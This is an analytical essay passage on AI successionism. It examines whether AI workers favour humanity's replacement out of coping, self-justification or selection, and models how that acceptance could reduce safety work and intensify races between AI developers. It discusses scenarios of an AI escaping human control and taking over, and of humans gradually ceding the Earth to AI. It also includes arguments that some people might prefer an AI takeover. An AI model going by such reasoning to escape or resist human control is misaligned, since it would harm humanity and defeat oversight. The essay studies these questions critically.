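Researchers can't ethically convince people that they and their children are about to die and then test whether they come to favour that outcome. Studies therefore have to use milder losses, and it is hard to tell whether the effects would be larger or smaller for extinction.

The effects might be larger among AI workers, because people in the Kay studies adjusted only to outcomes they cared about, and most people care a great deal about extinction. AI workers also have years to adjust, among colleagues in the same situation, whereas the students in the replication had at most five minutes to write their essays. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious groups whose prophecies failed. Those cases are closer to a career because people gave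 up far more than five minutes.

But some prospects may be too horrible for people to adjust to. Laurin and colleagues doubt that Americans would make peace with the government suddenly deciding to arrange everyone's marriage, even if the policy were certain to take effect. Most people would find extinction at least as abhorrent. People can play down a moderate change for the worse, such as higher fees, by telling themselves that they will manage. They cannot tell themselves that about their own death, although some might find comfort in the idea that something better will follow.

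Successionism is also an elaborate view, which may include a theory of consciousness, a view about future generations and an argument that attachment to one's own species is a prejudice. These experiments measured simple ratings, and Kay and colleagues say they were studying how people evaluate an outcome more than the reasons people construct for it. A student can rate a fee increase slightly less harshly without developing a theory of why universities should charge more. The experiments suggest that a feeling of inevitability might make people more receptive to successionist theories, but they don't show that it could make people adopt one.

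The evidence applies better to AI taking control than to human extinction, because people have to survive a change to get used to it. People living under AI rule could decide that it isn't so bad, much as some Americans did with a president they had opposed. Laurin's field studies suggest that approval could rise after each transfer of power, even among people who dislike how the AI performs.

### People who agreed before they joined

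If successionism is more common among AI company staff than among other people, the reason may be *selection*, meaning that people who already held the view were more likely to take the jobs.

A made-up example shows how large the effect of self-selection could be. Of 10,000 engineers, 500 favour succession and 9,500 do not. If 30 per cent of the successionists and 9 per cent of the others join AI companies, the companies will employ 150 successionists and 855 others. Without anyone changing their mind, successionists will then make up about 15 per cent of the companies' engineers, compared with 5 per cent of all the engineers.

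Departures can have a similar effect. If 200 of the engineers who oppose succession resign over the following two years and all the successionists stay, the successionist share rises to about 19 per cent. A researcher who surveyed the staff at the start and end of that period might think the companies had converted people. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to follow individuals, including those who leave.

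Selection and self-justification can also work together. A student who is mildly sympathetic to succession may take a job that a more worried student would refuse, and then become more sympathetic to justify taking it. The job would have changed his view, but comparing his view with the general public's would exaggerate the change.

If successionists joined AI companies because of their belief, they did not adopt it to excuse working there. They may still have reasoned badly, since they could have adopted the belief for comfort.

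### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Kay, Laurin and Vaidis ran their experiments on voters, students, drivers and smokers, not AI workers, but the experiments suggest ways to test the charge of motivated reasoning on people who build AI. In the table, "argument" means that people hold the view because they find the reasons for it convincing.

| | Coping | Self-justification | Argument | Selection |
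|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the belief come before or after the job? | Either, once replacement seems inevitable | After | Either, once they meet the argument | Before |
| Do builders hold it more than similar outsiders? | Only if they are surer that replacement is coming | Yes | Only if they know the arguments better | Yes |
| What if a pause starts to look feasible? | It weakens | It persists or grows | Little change | Little change |
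| What happens after they leave the industry? | Little change, unless they stop expecting replacement | It may fade | Little change | Little change |

Researchers could test whether the belief precedes the job by questioning people when they apply to AI companies and again a year or two later. Applicants who were narrowly rejected would make a good comparison group, because they wanted the same work and probably had similar views. If those who got jobs became more favourable to succession than those who did not, selection could not easily explain the difference. Laurin's Trump study used the simplest version of this method, questioning the same people before and after the inauguration.

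AI engineers are younger and more technically educated than most people, and probably read more about artificial minds, so the general public is a poor comparison group. A better one would be programmers of the same age who have read the same arguments but work on, say, medical imaging. If AI engineers were still much more favourable to AI succession, the arguments alone would not explain the gap. Researchers would still need to find out whether the engineers came to favour succession to justify their work or chose the work because they already favoured it.

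Of these studies, the speed-limit and phone experiments come closest to testing what happens when a pause looks feasible. Participants who thought they might escape a restriction liked it less. If people approve of AI replacement to cope with it, they should likewise approve of it less when they learn that companies can stop. Engineers who approve of it because they feel guilty about building it should approve as much as before, or more.

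Researchers could test both predictions in one experiment. They could randomly give AI workers and members of the public one of two accurate articles, either about the companies' pauses in 2026 and earlier cases of restraint, or about the pressures that make a lasting pause unlikely. Everyone would then rate how good or bad it would be for AI to replace humanity. The question would have to be about replacement itself, because successionists who are particular about what replaces us may favour a pause as a chance to build a better successor. If the article about restraint made the public less favourable to replacement but did not change AI workers' ratings, that would be evidence of coping among the public and self-justification among AI workers. However, one article may not change a firm opinion about whether AI can be stopped, so the researchers would also have to check that people believed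 what they read.

The prediction that enthusiasm for succession fades after people leave the industry is the weakest. A former engineer no longer has to justify going to work, but he still has to justify what he built, and he may own shares in the company. Some people also resign because they have already changed their minds. People who lose their jobs when a company closes or drops a project would be a better test, since they did not choose the timing. If their enthusiasm faded over the next few years while that of former colleagues still in the industry did not, their jobs had probably helped sustain it.

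## Does a suspect motive count against the belief?

Even if a study showed that an engineer had come to favour succession because it eased his conscience, succession might still be good. The *genetic fallacy* is concluding that a belief is false merely because of how someone came to hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a very unreliable way to learn chemistry, but experiments later confirmed the ring.

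C. S. Lewis mocked a similar mistake by inventing Ezekiel Bulver, who assumes his opponents are wrong and goes straight to explaining what led them to their error. A critic who treats a story about guilty engineers as a refutation of successionism makes the same mistake.

Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Yudkowsky points out that people trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, not because they can check its calculations. If they learned that it picked moves at random, they would stop trusting it, even though some random moves are good.

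### What a debunking argument has to show

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that a legitimate argument from origins takes:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth, so it could easily have produced the belief even if the belief were false.
3. The person is therefore not justified in holding the belief, unless other reasons support it.

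The simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane also describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. If guilt would have led the engineer to approve of whatever AI he was building, his approval is like the mother's admiration.

Critics of successionism often underestimate how hard it is to establish what caused a belief. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, an AI engineer might read Derek Shiller's defence of replacement only because of his job, and then find it convincing. To debunk the engineer's belief, critics would have to show that his job did more than draw his attention to the argument.

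A bad motive can also lead someone to good reasons. Some writers have speculated that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane replies that even if the disease gave Marx the idea, it might also have driven him to look for good reasons, and those reasons might have sustained his belief. The belief would then be justified. It would be a rationalization only if the disease had also distorted Marx's judgement of the reasons. Critics of an engineer who favours succession therefore need to know how he judges arguments as well as why he began looking for them. One sign of rationalization would be demanding much more of arguments against succession than of arguments for it.

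*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* raises a related objection to explaining moral beliefs by psychological and social causes alone. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, such an explanation leaves something out. Similarly, nobody could fully explain why competent mathematicians believe a theorem without mentioning that they understood the proof. So critics can't assume that a psychological explanation of successionists' beliefs is complete.

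Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from *anti-reliable* ones, which produce more false beliefs than true ones. A magic eight-ball, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but right about half the time. Someone who always believed the opposite of what experts say would be anti-reliable. Klement counts wishful thinking as merely unreliable. If successionists believe what they would like to be true, other people can infer very little from that belief, and can't conclude that it is false.

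### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that replacement would be good, and then hears an expert's opinion. How much she should change her mind depends on how much more likely the expert is to endorse replacement if it would be good than if it would not. The chances of endorsement in this table are made up.

| | Would endorse if replacement is good | Would endorse if it is not | Her estimate if the expert endorses it | Her estimate if the expert declines |
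|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Interested expert | 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |

These estimates come from imagining 100 claims like this one, of which 20 are true and 80 false. A disinterested expert endorses 12 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so 12 of his 28 endorsements are correct, or 43 per cent. An interested expert endorses 16 of the true claims and 56 of the false ones, so 16 of his 72 endorsements are correct, or 22 per cent, which is hardly better than the 20 per cent of all the claims that are true.

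If she thought the expert was disinterested and later found out that he owned shares in an AI company, she should lower her estimate from 43 per cent to 22. She should go below her starting estimate of 20 per cent only if he were more likely to endorse replacement when it would be bad than when it would be good. His shares make him too ready to endorse it, but they don't have that effect. If he endorsed replacement 70 per cent of the time when it was good and 80 per cent of the time when it was not, she should go down to 18 per cent.

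When an expert has a motive to endorse replacement, his refusal to do so lowers her estimate by about six points, while his endorsement raises it by only two. So an engineer who rejects succession, even though believing in it would ease his conscience, gives her more information than a colleague who accepts it. The difference is smaller if he has already eased his conscience in another way, such as by deciding that the risk is small.

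She usually won't know the expert's motives, because researchers haven't yet run the studies that could distinguish self-justification from honest argument. If she thinks he is as likely to be self-interested as not, his endorsement should raise her estimate to 28 per cent.

Agreement among many people adds evidence only if they reached their views independently. Ten interested experts who did so would together raise her estimate to about 49 per cent, more than one disinterested expert could. But ten colleagues who own the same shares and read the same essays may add little more evidence than one. This matters for claims such as Dan Faggella's that most people at his symposium disagreed with Brad Carson about keeping AI a tool. Klement argues that if someone calls a view probably true because so many people hold it, it is fair to reply that something other than its truth, such as a motive,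 explains why they hold it.

### Arguments that other people can check

When an expert gives an argument, others can assess it without relying on his word. A mathematician might work on a proof only to win a promotion, but other mathematicians can check each step, and his ambition doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. His motives can still affect how carefully they should check. Klement describes a mathematician who trusts his own long and surprising proof because he is usually right. If someone reminds him that he wrote it under pressure to publish, he has reason to trust it less until he has rechecked it.

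In a 2026 essay from Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues suspect AI executives of believing their own hype. They also think that academics, writers and artists are accepting weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But they add that these critics are also experts on the institutions that AI may damage, so their position might sharpen their judgement rather than distort it. Kumar and colleagues examine the arguments to find out which it does.

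They reject the claim that using chatbots does serious environmental harm. By their figures, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does. Yet they take the warnings about mass unemployment and human extinction seriously, even though the critics have just as strong a motive to accept those. Nobody could have worked out which of these arguments was weak from the motive alone.

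Readers who check an argument step by step can still miss what its author left out, and knowing the author's motive helps them see where to look. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* imagines a drug company scientist honestly trying to show that a new drug doesn't cause a particular side effect. The scientist succeeds, but spends so much effort on that side effect that nobody notices another one. Similarly, a successionist at an AI company could make a careful case that artificial minds might be happy without asking whether anything his company is building would be happy.

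Some premises can't be checked this way. Shiller's arithmetic about resources is easy to follow, but he also assumes that people have reason to make room for happier beings who don't exist yet. Someone can defend that assumption with a more general principle, and that principle with another, but eventually they have to say that it just seems right. Kahane thinks debunking matters most at this point. If a belief rests on an intuition alone, and something unrelated to the truth produced the intuition, the belief may have no support left.

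Kahane adds that arguments of this kind depend on *objectivism*, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone feels about them. Many people think that value depends on what we ultimately care about. If they are right, there is no independent truth about succession that guilt could obscure. A successionist who held this view could admit that his enthusiasm began as guilt and still see no reason to give it up. Critics could still ask whether he has understood what he cares about, and whether he would want AI successors even if he believed people could stop AI.

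### The dispute over Kulveit's method

Jan Kulveit leaves most of his arguments against successionism to an appendix of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologize political opponents before answering their arguments. Ngo agreed that the forces that spread ideas are powerful and underrated, but he thought a reader who disagreed with Kulveit about AI would reject the general theory of how ideas spread along with the example of successionism. He would have preferred three posts. One would explain, in terms both sides could accept, how systems of ideas spread. Another would argue that successionism is false, and only the last would explain its appeal.

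Ngo also thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. He described Kulveit's essay as a new weapon for the safety movement, more sophisticated than the accelerationists' habit of calling their opponents neurotic. Another reader had already turned Kulveit's counterarguments into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". After seeing Ngo's comment, this reader felt bad about supplying ammunition.

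Kulveit accepted part of this. He said he had similar concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and had made notes on them, but that others had already written good posts on the subject. He conceded that he should have used several examples, but defended using at least one because readers who get only the abstract theory tend not to see the point. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads usually weakens it.

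I think this last remark supports Ngo. If the explanation weakens true and false ideologies alike, a reader who finds successionism less attractive after reading Kulveit has learned nothing about whether it is true. Weakening an ideology may still be useful if it is spreading faster than its arguments deserve, but people would need to examine the arguments to know whether it is.

Another commenter thought that Kulveit left out the possibility that people reach successionism by a reliable process, such as thinking carefully about value and consciousness. According to *reliabilism*, a belief produced by such a process is justified. The commenter worried that ignoring this possibility would let someone explain away nearly any belief, because almost every belief comforts someone. A third commenter agreed, and complained that calling the accusation "memetics" makes it sound scientific when nobody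 has tested it.

Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, like the rule that drivers stop at red lights. Successionism isn't useful in this way, so he thinks its spread needs a different explanation. He doubts that good arguments explain it, because people easily find clever reasons for anything in ethics and long-range forecasting.

Comfort and guilt are more worrying influences on a belief when nothing else corrects people's mistakes. Drivers who ignore red lights soon find out that they were wrong, but nobody gets feedback on the value of a civilisation of AIs. This difference is a good answer to the charge that Kulveit's method undermines all beliefs. He allows that some successionists reason rigorously, though he guesses that they account for little of the view's spread.

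But Kulveit's answer applies equally to his own view that successionism is false and dangerous, which is also a position in ethics and long-range forecasting. If people can find clever reasons for anything in ethics, they can find them for keeping humanity in charge. His answer gives everyone a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't justify doubting the case for succession more than the case for human survival.

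He could try to break the tie by pointing out that almost no philosophers endorse successionism. But Kahane mentions a similar consensus that may reflect who becomes a philosopher. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Kahane, drawing on the philosopher Tim Mulgan, says that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, but few of them become philosophers. If students who are open to replacing humanity also tend to leave philosophy, the consensus against successionism is weaker evidence than it looks.

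### The same test for people who fear AI

People who warn about AI have motives too. The commenter who brought up reliabilism cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that some of them enjoy feeling that they have secret knowledge on which everything depends. The commenter thinks this may be true of some people but doubts that it explains what most thoughtful ones believe. He sees no reason to be more suspicious of them than of successionists, unless one has already decided which side is wrong.

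Certainty of doom can also be comforting. The commenter who announced that the forum LessWrong was featuring *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether it comforted him. Someone who already expects the worst isn't much hurt by further bad news, and can keep trying for the sake of dignity without feeling that the fate of the universe depends on whether he is good enough. The commenter wasn't sure he thought this way, but he called the idea "kind of a relief".

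The coping explanation can also be applied to pessimism about AI. Successionists and pessimists may both exaggerate how inevitable disaster is because they want to stop feeling responsible for it, though only successionists call the outcome good. But this explanation applies only to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Andrew Critch thinks humanity will probably not survive AI but still works to improve its chances, so his pessimism gives him no escape from feeling responsible.

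Safety researchers also have salaries and reputations that depend on AI being dangerous. *AI as a psychosocial singularity* argues that people's thinking becomes more distorted the closer they get to the centre of either AI development or AI safety. If so, a listener should discount a safety researcher's warning as she would an engineer's reassurance. If a researcher would warn of catastrophe 80 per cent of the time when it was coming and 70 per cent of the time when it wasn't, she learns very little from his warning and would learn more from his evidence.

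Shiller and Robin Hanson suspect that people want humanity to continue because they are biased towards their own kind. Evolution could easily explain such a bias, since animals that cared about themselves and their relatives left more descendants. It would have given us this attachment whether or not humans deserve to inherit the future. So the feeling that human survival is so important is weak evidence that it is.

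But Shiller can't discredit attachment to humanity in this way without also casting doubt on his own concern for all possible minds. Kahane makes this point about utilitarians who say that evolution explains only our concern for those close to us, and that reason tells us to extend it to everyone. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone tells him that his garden isn't special and he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for our relatives, it may also discredit the wider concern we reach by extending it.

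Kahane thinks the argument may go further, because evolution can also explain why we think pain is bad and our own lives matter. A person who accepted every debunking argument of this kind might be left with no values at all. Few people on either side of the succession debate would accept that. Anyone who wants to keep some of their values needs a reason to trust those and not others, and can't get one from evolution alone.

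### What the charge can establish

A finding of motivated reasoning would matter most where outsiders have to take insiders' word for something. Anyone can read Shiller's case that some possible artificial minds would deserve to replace us, so his motives make little difference. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the systems AI companies are now building would be good successors, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. If a researcher with shares in one of these companies says its next model would be a good successor, the public should give that claim very little weight until independent researchers have examined the model.

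A strong motive can also be a reason not to let someone decide, even if he might decide correctly. Judges step aside from cases in which they have money at stake, and nobody has to prove first that they would rule unfairly. For the same reason, AI engineers shouldn't have the only say in certifying a successor to humanity, and neither should safety researchers whose careers depend on finding dangers.

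The engineer himself has more to do if he discovers that guilt drew him to successionism. Yudkowsky observes that people find support everywhere for an idea they already hold. He therefore advises them to doubt beliefs that came from a source they no longer trust, without simply adopting the opposite view. The engineer should reconsider the arguments he came across after he was already inclined to agree. He might honestly return to successionism, but he should be very suspicious if every one of those arguments still seems right.

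Studying a successionist's motives can't show whether he should hold the belief. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* liked Kulveit's explanation but said it doesn't settle whether humans are the best long-term stewards of what is valuable. Another, who says he has no such motive because he doesn't work in AI, defended building powerful AI as insurance. He thinks that if people are at serious risk of destroying themselves with new technologies, they probably will before long, with or without AI. An AI much more capable than we are could at least protect itself, so some intelligence would survive in the solar system, and it might be kind enough to save us too. To answer him, critics would have to show that humanity's chances without AI are better than he believes, or that a solar system inhabited only by AIs might be worth very little.

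## How accepting replacement could change safety effort and racing

The less someone values a world of AIs, the more reason they have to work to prevent one. Someone who thinks it would be worth nothing should give up a great deal to keep AI under human control, while someone who thinks it nearly as good as a human future should give up very little. Larry Page, who called Elon Musk a speciesist, has reportedly also dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Someone who sincerely believes that has no reason to support those efforts.

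### When safety work is worth its cost

The following example uses invented numbers. A good human future is worth 1, and a future run by an AI that escaped human control is worth *v*. Without safety work, people lose control with probability *p*. Safety work cuts that probability to *q* but sacrifices value *c* on the same scale.

- Without the work, the expected value is (1 − *p*) + *pv*, which equals 1 − *p*(1 − *v*).
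- With the work, it is 1 − *q*(1 − *v*) − *c*.

The work is therefore worth doing only if (*p* − *q*)(1 − *v*) is greater than *c*. For example, if it cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and *c* is 0.03, it is worth doing for anyone who puts *v* below 0.8.

| Value of the escaped AI's future (*v*) | Benefit of safety work | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the AIs suffer) | 0.30 | +0.27 |
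| 0 | 0.15 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | +0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | −0.015 |

In practice people choose among many safety measures, and some achieve much more than others. Suppose our future is worth 1, the risk of losing it is 20 per cent, and five measures costing 0.01 each would cut that risk by 6, 4, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. Someone who values the AI's future at 0 would adopt the best four, leaving a risk of 5.5 per cent. At 0.5 she would adopt three, leaving 7 per cent. At 0.8 she would adopt one, leaving 14 per cent, and at 0.9 she would adopt none. On these numbers mild acceptance does little harm, and most of the damage comes from people who think the AI's future almost as good as ours.

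Few people would have such a high *v* if they counted everything they care about. Suppose half of an engineer's concern is for the universe at large, and he values the AI's future at 0.9 on that count. The other half is for himself and his family, who would die, so it adds 0. His overall *v* is then only 0.45, and the safety work is still worth doing.

A company may neglect safety even if none of its staff are successionists, because it pays for all of its safety work but bears only part of the loss if humanity loses control. If it counts a tenth of that loss, it gains 0.015 from the work even when *v* is 0, which is half of what the work costs. Acceptance of replacement would then matter most among people who might make the company do more, such as regulators and employees willing to object.

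### A utilitarian who doubts the value of alignment

Matthew Barnett argued for a high *v* in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), before he co-founded Mechanize. A total utilitarian counts wellbeing equally, whoever has it. Alignment makes AIs share human preferences, but unaligned AIs could satisfy their own preferences instead. He concludes that alignment work is "plausibly approximately neutral" for total utilitarians, though he calls its value very uncertain.

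Alignment would matter to total utilitarians if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create other conscious beings. Barnett doubts both. He thinks octopuses and humans probably became conscious independently, since their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise in many kinds of complex mind. He also expects developers to train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same human data. Aligned AIs would follow human preferences, but few humans are total utilitarians, and many want things that conflict with creating more conscious beings. People who want to preserve wild places, for example, would stop AIs from covering them with data centres full of happy minds.

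Critics answered that most wellbeing would be created deliberately, by people or AIs, rather than as a by-product of ordinary work. Suppose someone devotes 1 per cent of all computing power to making happy minds, and each unit produces a thousand times as much wellbeing as a unit used for work. That 1 per cent would then produce about ten times as much wellbeing as all the rest. Some humans are known to want such a future. Unaligned AIs might want it too, but nobody knows, so a utilitarian has some reason to prefer human control and to doubt that *v* is close to 1.

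Barnett doesn't conclude that people should stop working on alignment, because he also cares about people alive now, and aligned AIs would probably keep them alive and improve their lives. But delay would deprive those people of benefits he expects to be very large. He thinks a long delay for the sake of alignment is clearly good only to someone who values the survival of the human species as such, a view he finds unappealing. He calls this a big reason he has little sympathy for pausing or slowing AI.

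This is unusually direct evidence for the critics, because Barnett himself connects his moral views to his opposition to a pause. He might have opposed a pause anyway, since he expects AI to bring large benefits. His reasoning also suggests that accepting replacement may weaken support for delay more than support for technical research, which can protect living people without delaying those benefits.

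### Shaping the successor instead of keeping control

The calculation changes for a demanding successionist, who would welcome only some successors. Suppose she thinks a worthy successor would be worth 3 and an unworthy one nothing. If an AI that escaped control has a 0.3 chance of being worthy, *v* is 0.9. Work on human control then slightly lowers the expected value by her own standards, from 0.98 to 0.965.

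But suppose that, for the same cost of 0.03, researchers could raise the chance that an escaped AI is worthy from 0.3 to 0.6. That would double *v* to 1.8 and raise the expected value to 1.13. She would then have good reason to fund safety research on whether AIs are conscious and how to make them kind, rather than on how to monitor them and shut them down.

Her work on the successor's character could also turn her from a lukewarm supporter of human control into an opponent of it. She prefers human control, which she values at 1, while the chance of a worthy successor is below one third. If her work raises the chance above that, she would prefer that the AI take over.

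This result assumes that a future under human control can never be worth more than 1. But if people stay in charge, they might study artificial minds for a century and then deliberately choose a worthy successor. Suppose a demanding successionist gives that a 50 per cent chance. Human control is then worth 2 on average, and the work that protects it raises the expected value from 1.78 to 1.915. Any chance above 5 per cent makes that work worthwhile. She therefore has strong reason to protect human control unless she is almost sure that people would never voluntarily hand over to a worthy AI.

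If she thought unworthy successors would suffer so much that their future was worth −1 rather than 0, *v* would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and work on human control would again be worth four times its cost.

Someone can also think very highly of an ideal successor without valuing an escaped AI at all. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), Scott Alexander wrote in a recent essay that people should simply ask an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. A reader could fully agree and still set *v* at 0 for the next AI that escapes from a company's computers.

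People disagree about how much the demanding successionist's research would differ from ordinary safety work. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant argues that anyone who wants to build a flourishing, conscious superintelligence still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned one would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing. Another replies that a misaligned AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do that very well and wipe out humanity as a side effect.

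Giving an AI a goal it will keep is harder than the reply implies. If developers can't reliably make an AI pursue human wellbeing, they probably can't make it pursue its own wellbeing either, at least not in a form a utilitarian would recognise. Research on giving AIs stable and intended goals would therefore help both people who accept replacement and people who don't. They would disagree about which goals to give, and about research that lets humans correct or switch off an AI that has developed good goals of its own.

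### How acceptance could intensify a race

Safety effort also depends on rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is small, teams differ little in ability, so a team can greatly improve its chances of winning by choosing less safety.

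In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level, *s*. One team considers cutting its level by a tiny amount, *ε*.

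1. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because it makes a difference only if the AI works. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, they take every precaution. The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

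Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone values a disaster at 0. If teams instead value it at *v*, each extra disaster lowers their utility by only 1 − *v*, so the expected loss from reducing safety falls to *ε*(1 − *v*)/*n*. The gain stays at *εse*/*µ*, because a disaster is worth *v* to the team whoever causes it. The new equilibrium is *s* = *µ*(1 − *v*)/(*en*). The original formula gives the same result if enmity rises from *e* to *e*/(1 − *v*). With *v* at 0.5, an enmity of 0.4 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.8 with *v* at 0.

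The table applies this to two teams with *µ* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.4. The middle row, where the teams differ, comes from solving similar equations.

| Who values a disaster at 0.5 instead of 0? | Safety of team A | Safety of team B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Team A only | 0.52 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Both teams | 0.375 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

In the middle row, Team B fears disaster as much as before, but it cuts its precautions from 0.75 to 0.58 to keep up. So a single company that half accepts replacement could make the whole industry more dangerous.

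When teams know one another's abilities, the leading team wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If its ability exceeds the runner-up's by *d*, it can choose safety of up to *d*/*e* before the runner-up would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.4, the limit is 0.75. If the runner-up values disaster at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.375. The leader's own aversion to disaster doesn't raise the limit, because the limit depends on how willing the runner-up is to risk disaster.

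The case is worse still when *v* is greater than 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0.4 values a rival's success at 0.6. If it values disaster at 0.7, it would rather let an AI take over than let the rival win. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out of their model. An executive who feels only ordinary rivalry might have the same preference if they are fairly relaxed about AI replacing humanity.

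### Successionists who don't care who wins

Those results assume that a team's enmity stays the same when it accepts replacement. A sincere successionist may care less about which company or country succeeds, because her loyalty is to minds or intelligence in general. If her enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while she values disaster at 0.5, the two changes cancel out and the chance of disaster in the two-team example stays at 25 per cent. If both teams' enmity falls to 0.1, they take every precaution.

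The people most likely to race recklessly are therefore those who have accepted replacement but still badly want to win. The self-justification explanation describes similar people, such as an engineer who adopts successionism to feel better about an ambitious career. He has come to accept disaster but is still ambitious. A philosopher who owns no shares in any company and reached the same view by argument would have less reason to hurry.

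Most of the pressure to race may have nothing to do with successionism. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies are racing because they want to make a lot of money and think that someone else will build the technology if they don't (transcript at openparliament.ca). He added that some people want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. In the table above, rivalry alone produces a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Krueger wants to restrict access to the enormous quantities of computer chips and energy that the companies need, so that nobody can keep up the present pace, and this would work whatever their motive.

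Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. This helps at any *v* below 1, but enmity has to fall further among people who accept replacement. When *v* is 0.5, enmity must be half as great as when *v* is 0 to produce the same level of safety.

### Critch's route to extinction without losing control

Andrew Critch thinks humanity is more likely to die out while its AIs still obey their owners than after an AI escapes control, which is where the danger begins in all these calculations. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimates an 85 per cent chance of extinction: 35 per cent that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die as a result, and 50 per cent that they survive this stage and then gradually cede the Earth to AI. He places most of the second risk between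 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

Once AGI can do every kind of human work, owners can automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that make and maintain machines. Critch calls these industries the *machine economy*, which could keep running and growing without any people. Farming, health care, education and entertainment serve humans rather than machines, and he expects this *human economy* to wither as the machine economy takes over. People would eventually die from pollution, resource shortages, war, or a combination of these.

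Critch believes this could happen if only 1 to 10 per cent of humanity tolerated it. Those people would gain power from automation, which would let them automate further, until AI replaced them too. Differences in growth rates make this more plausible. If fully automated businesses began with 5 per cent of the economy and grew by 30 per cent a year, while everything else grew by 3 per cent, they would make up half of the economy in about 13 years.

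Making AI obedient would not prevent this if its owners didn't mind extinction. By Critch's estimates, the chance of extinction would still be about 77 per cent even if the first AGIs were certain to stay under control, since he assigns 50 of the remaining 65 percentage points to the slower process. Because of this forecast, he now spends one to one and a half days a week on keeping AI under control and puts more of his effort into a health care company. He hopes that strong industries with human customers will lobby for laws that keep people alive and well. He also recommends laws requiring human involvement in industry, and social events that leave people glad to be human.

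Readers questioned several parts of this. One pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most political and economic power. On that view, the difficulty would be getting them to see the danger in time and agree on a remedy, and AI might help with both. Another asked how human industries could keep their influence over the law if people had lost their economic, political and military power. Critch answered that, almost by definition, people must keep some of that power to survive. He thinks they still have it in health care, because patients are the final customers. He did not explain in that answer how people could keep their power against faster-growing machines.

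It is also unclear how much of the process depends on accepting extinction. A factory owner who would be horrified by the end of humanity might still automate because his competitors did. Critch's definition of successionism also covers people who are merely selfish or shortsighted, and they could drive automation without asking whether replacement would be good. If they are the main cause, refuting the arguments for a worthy successor would hardly slow the process. Successionist beliefs would matter more later, once the danger was obvious and a government was deciding whether to intervene.

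### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians, despite their kinder motives, are a more serious threat than accelerationists. He reasons that utilitarians are more common among the leaders of AI companies and can discuss their views without shocking anyone. He adds that the danger would be real even if few of them wanted extinction.

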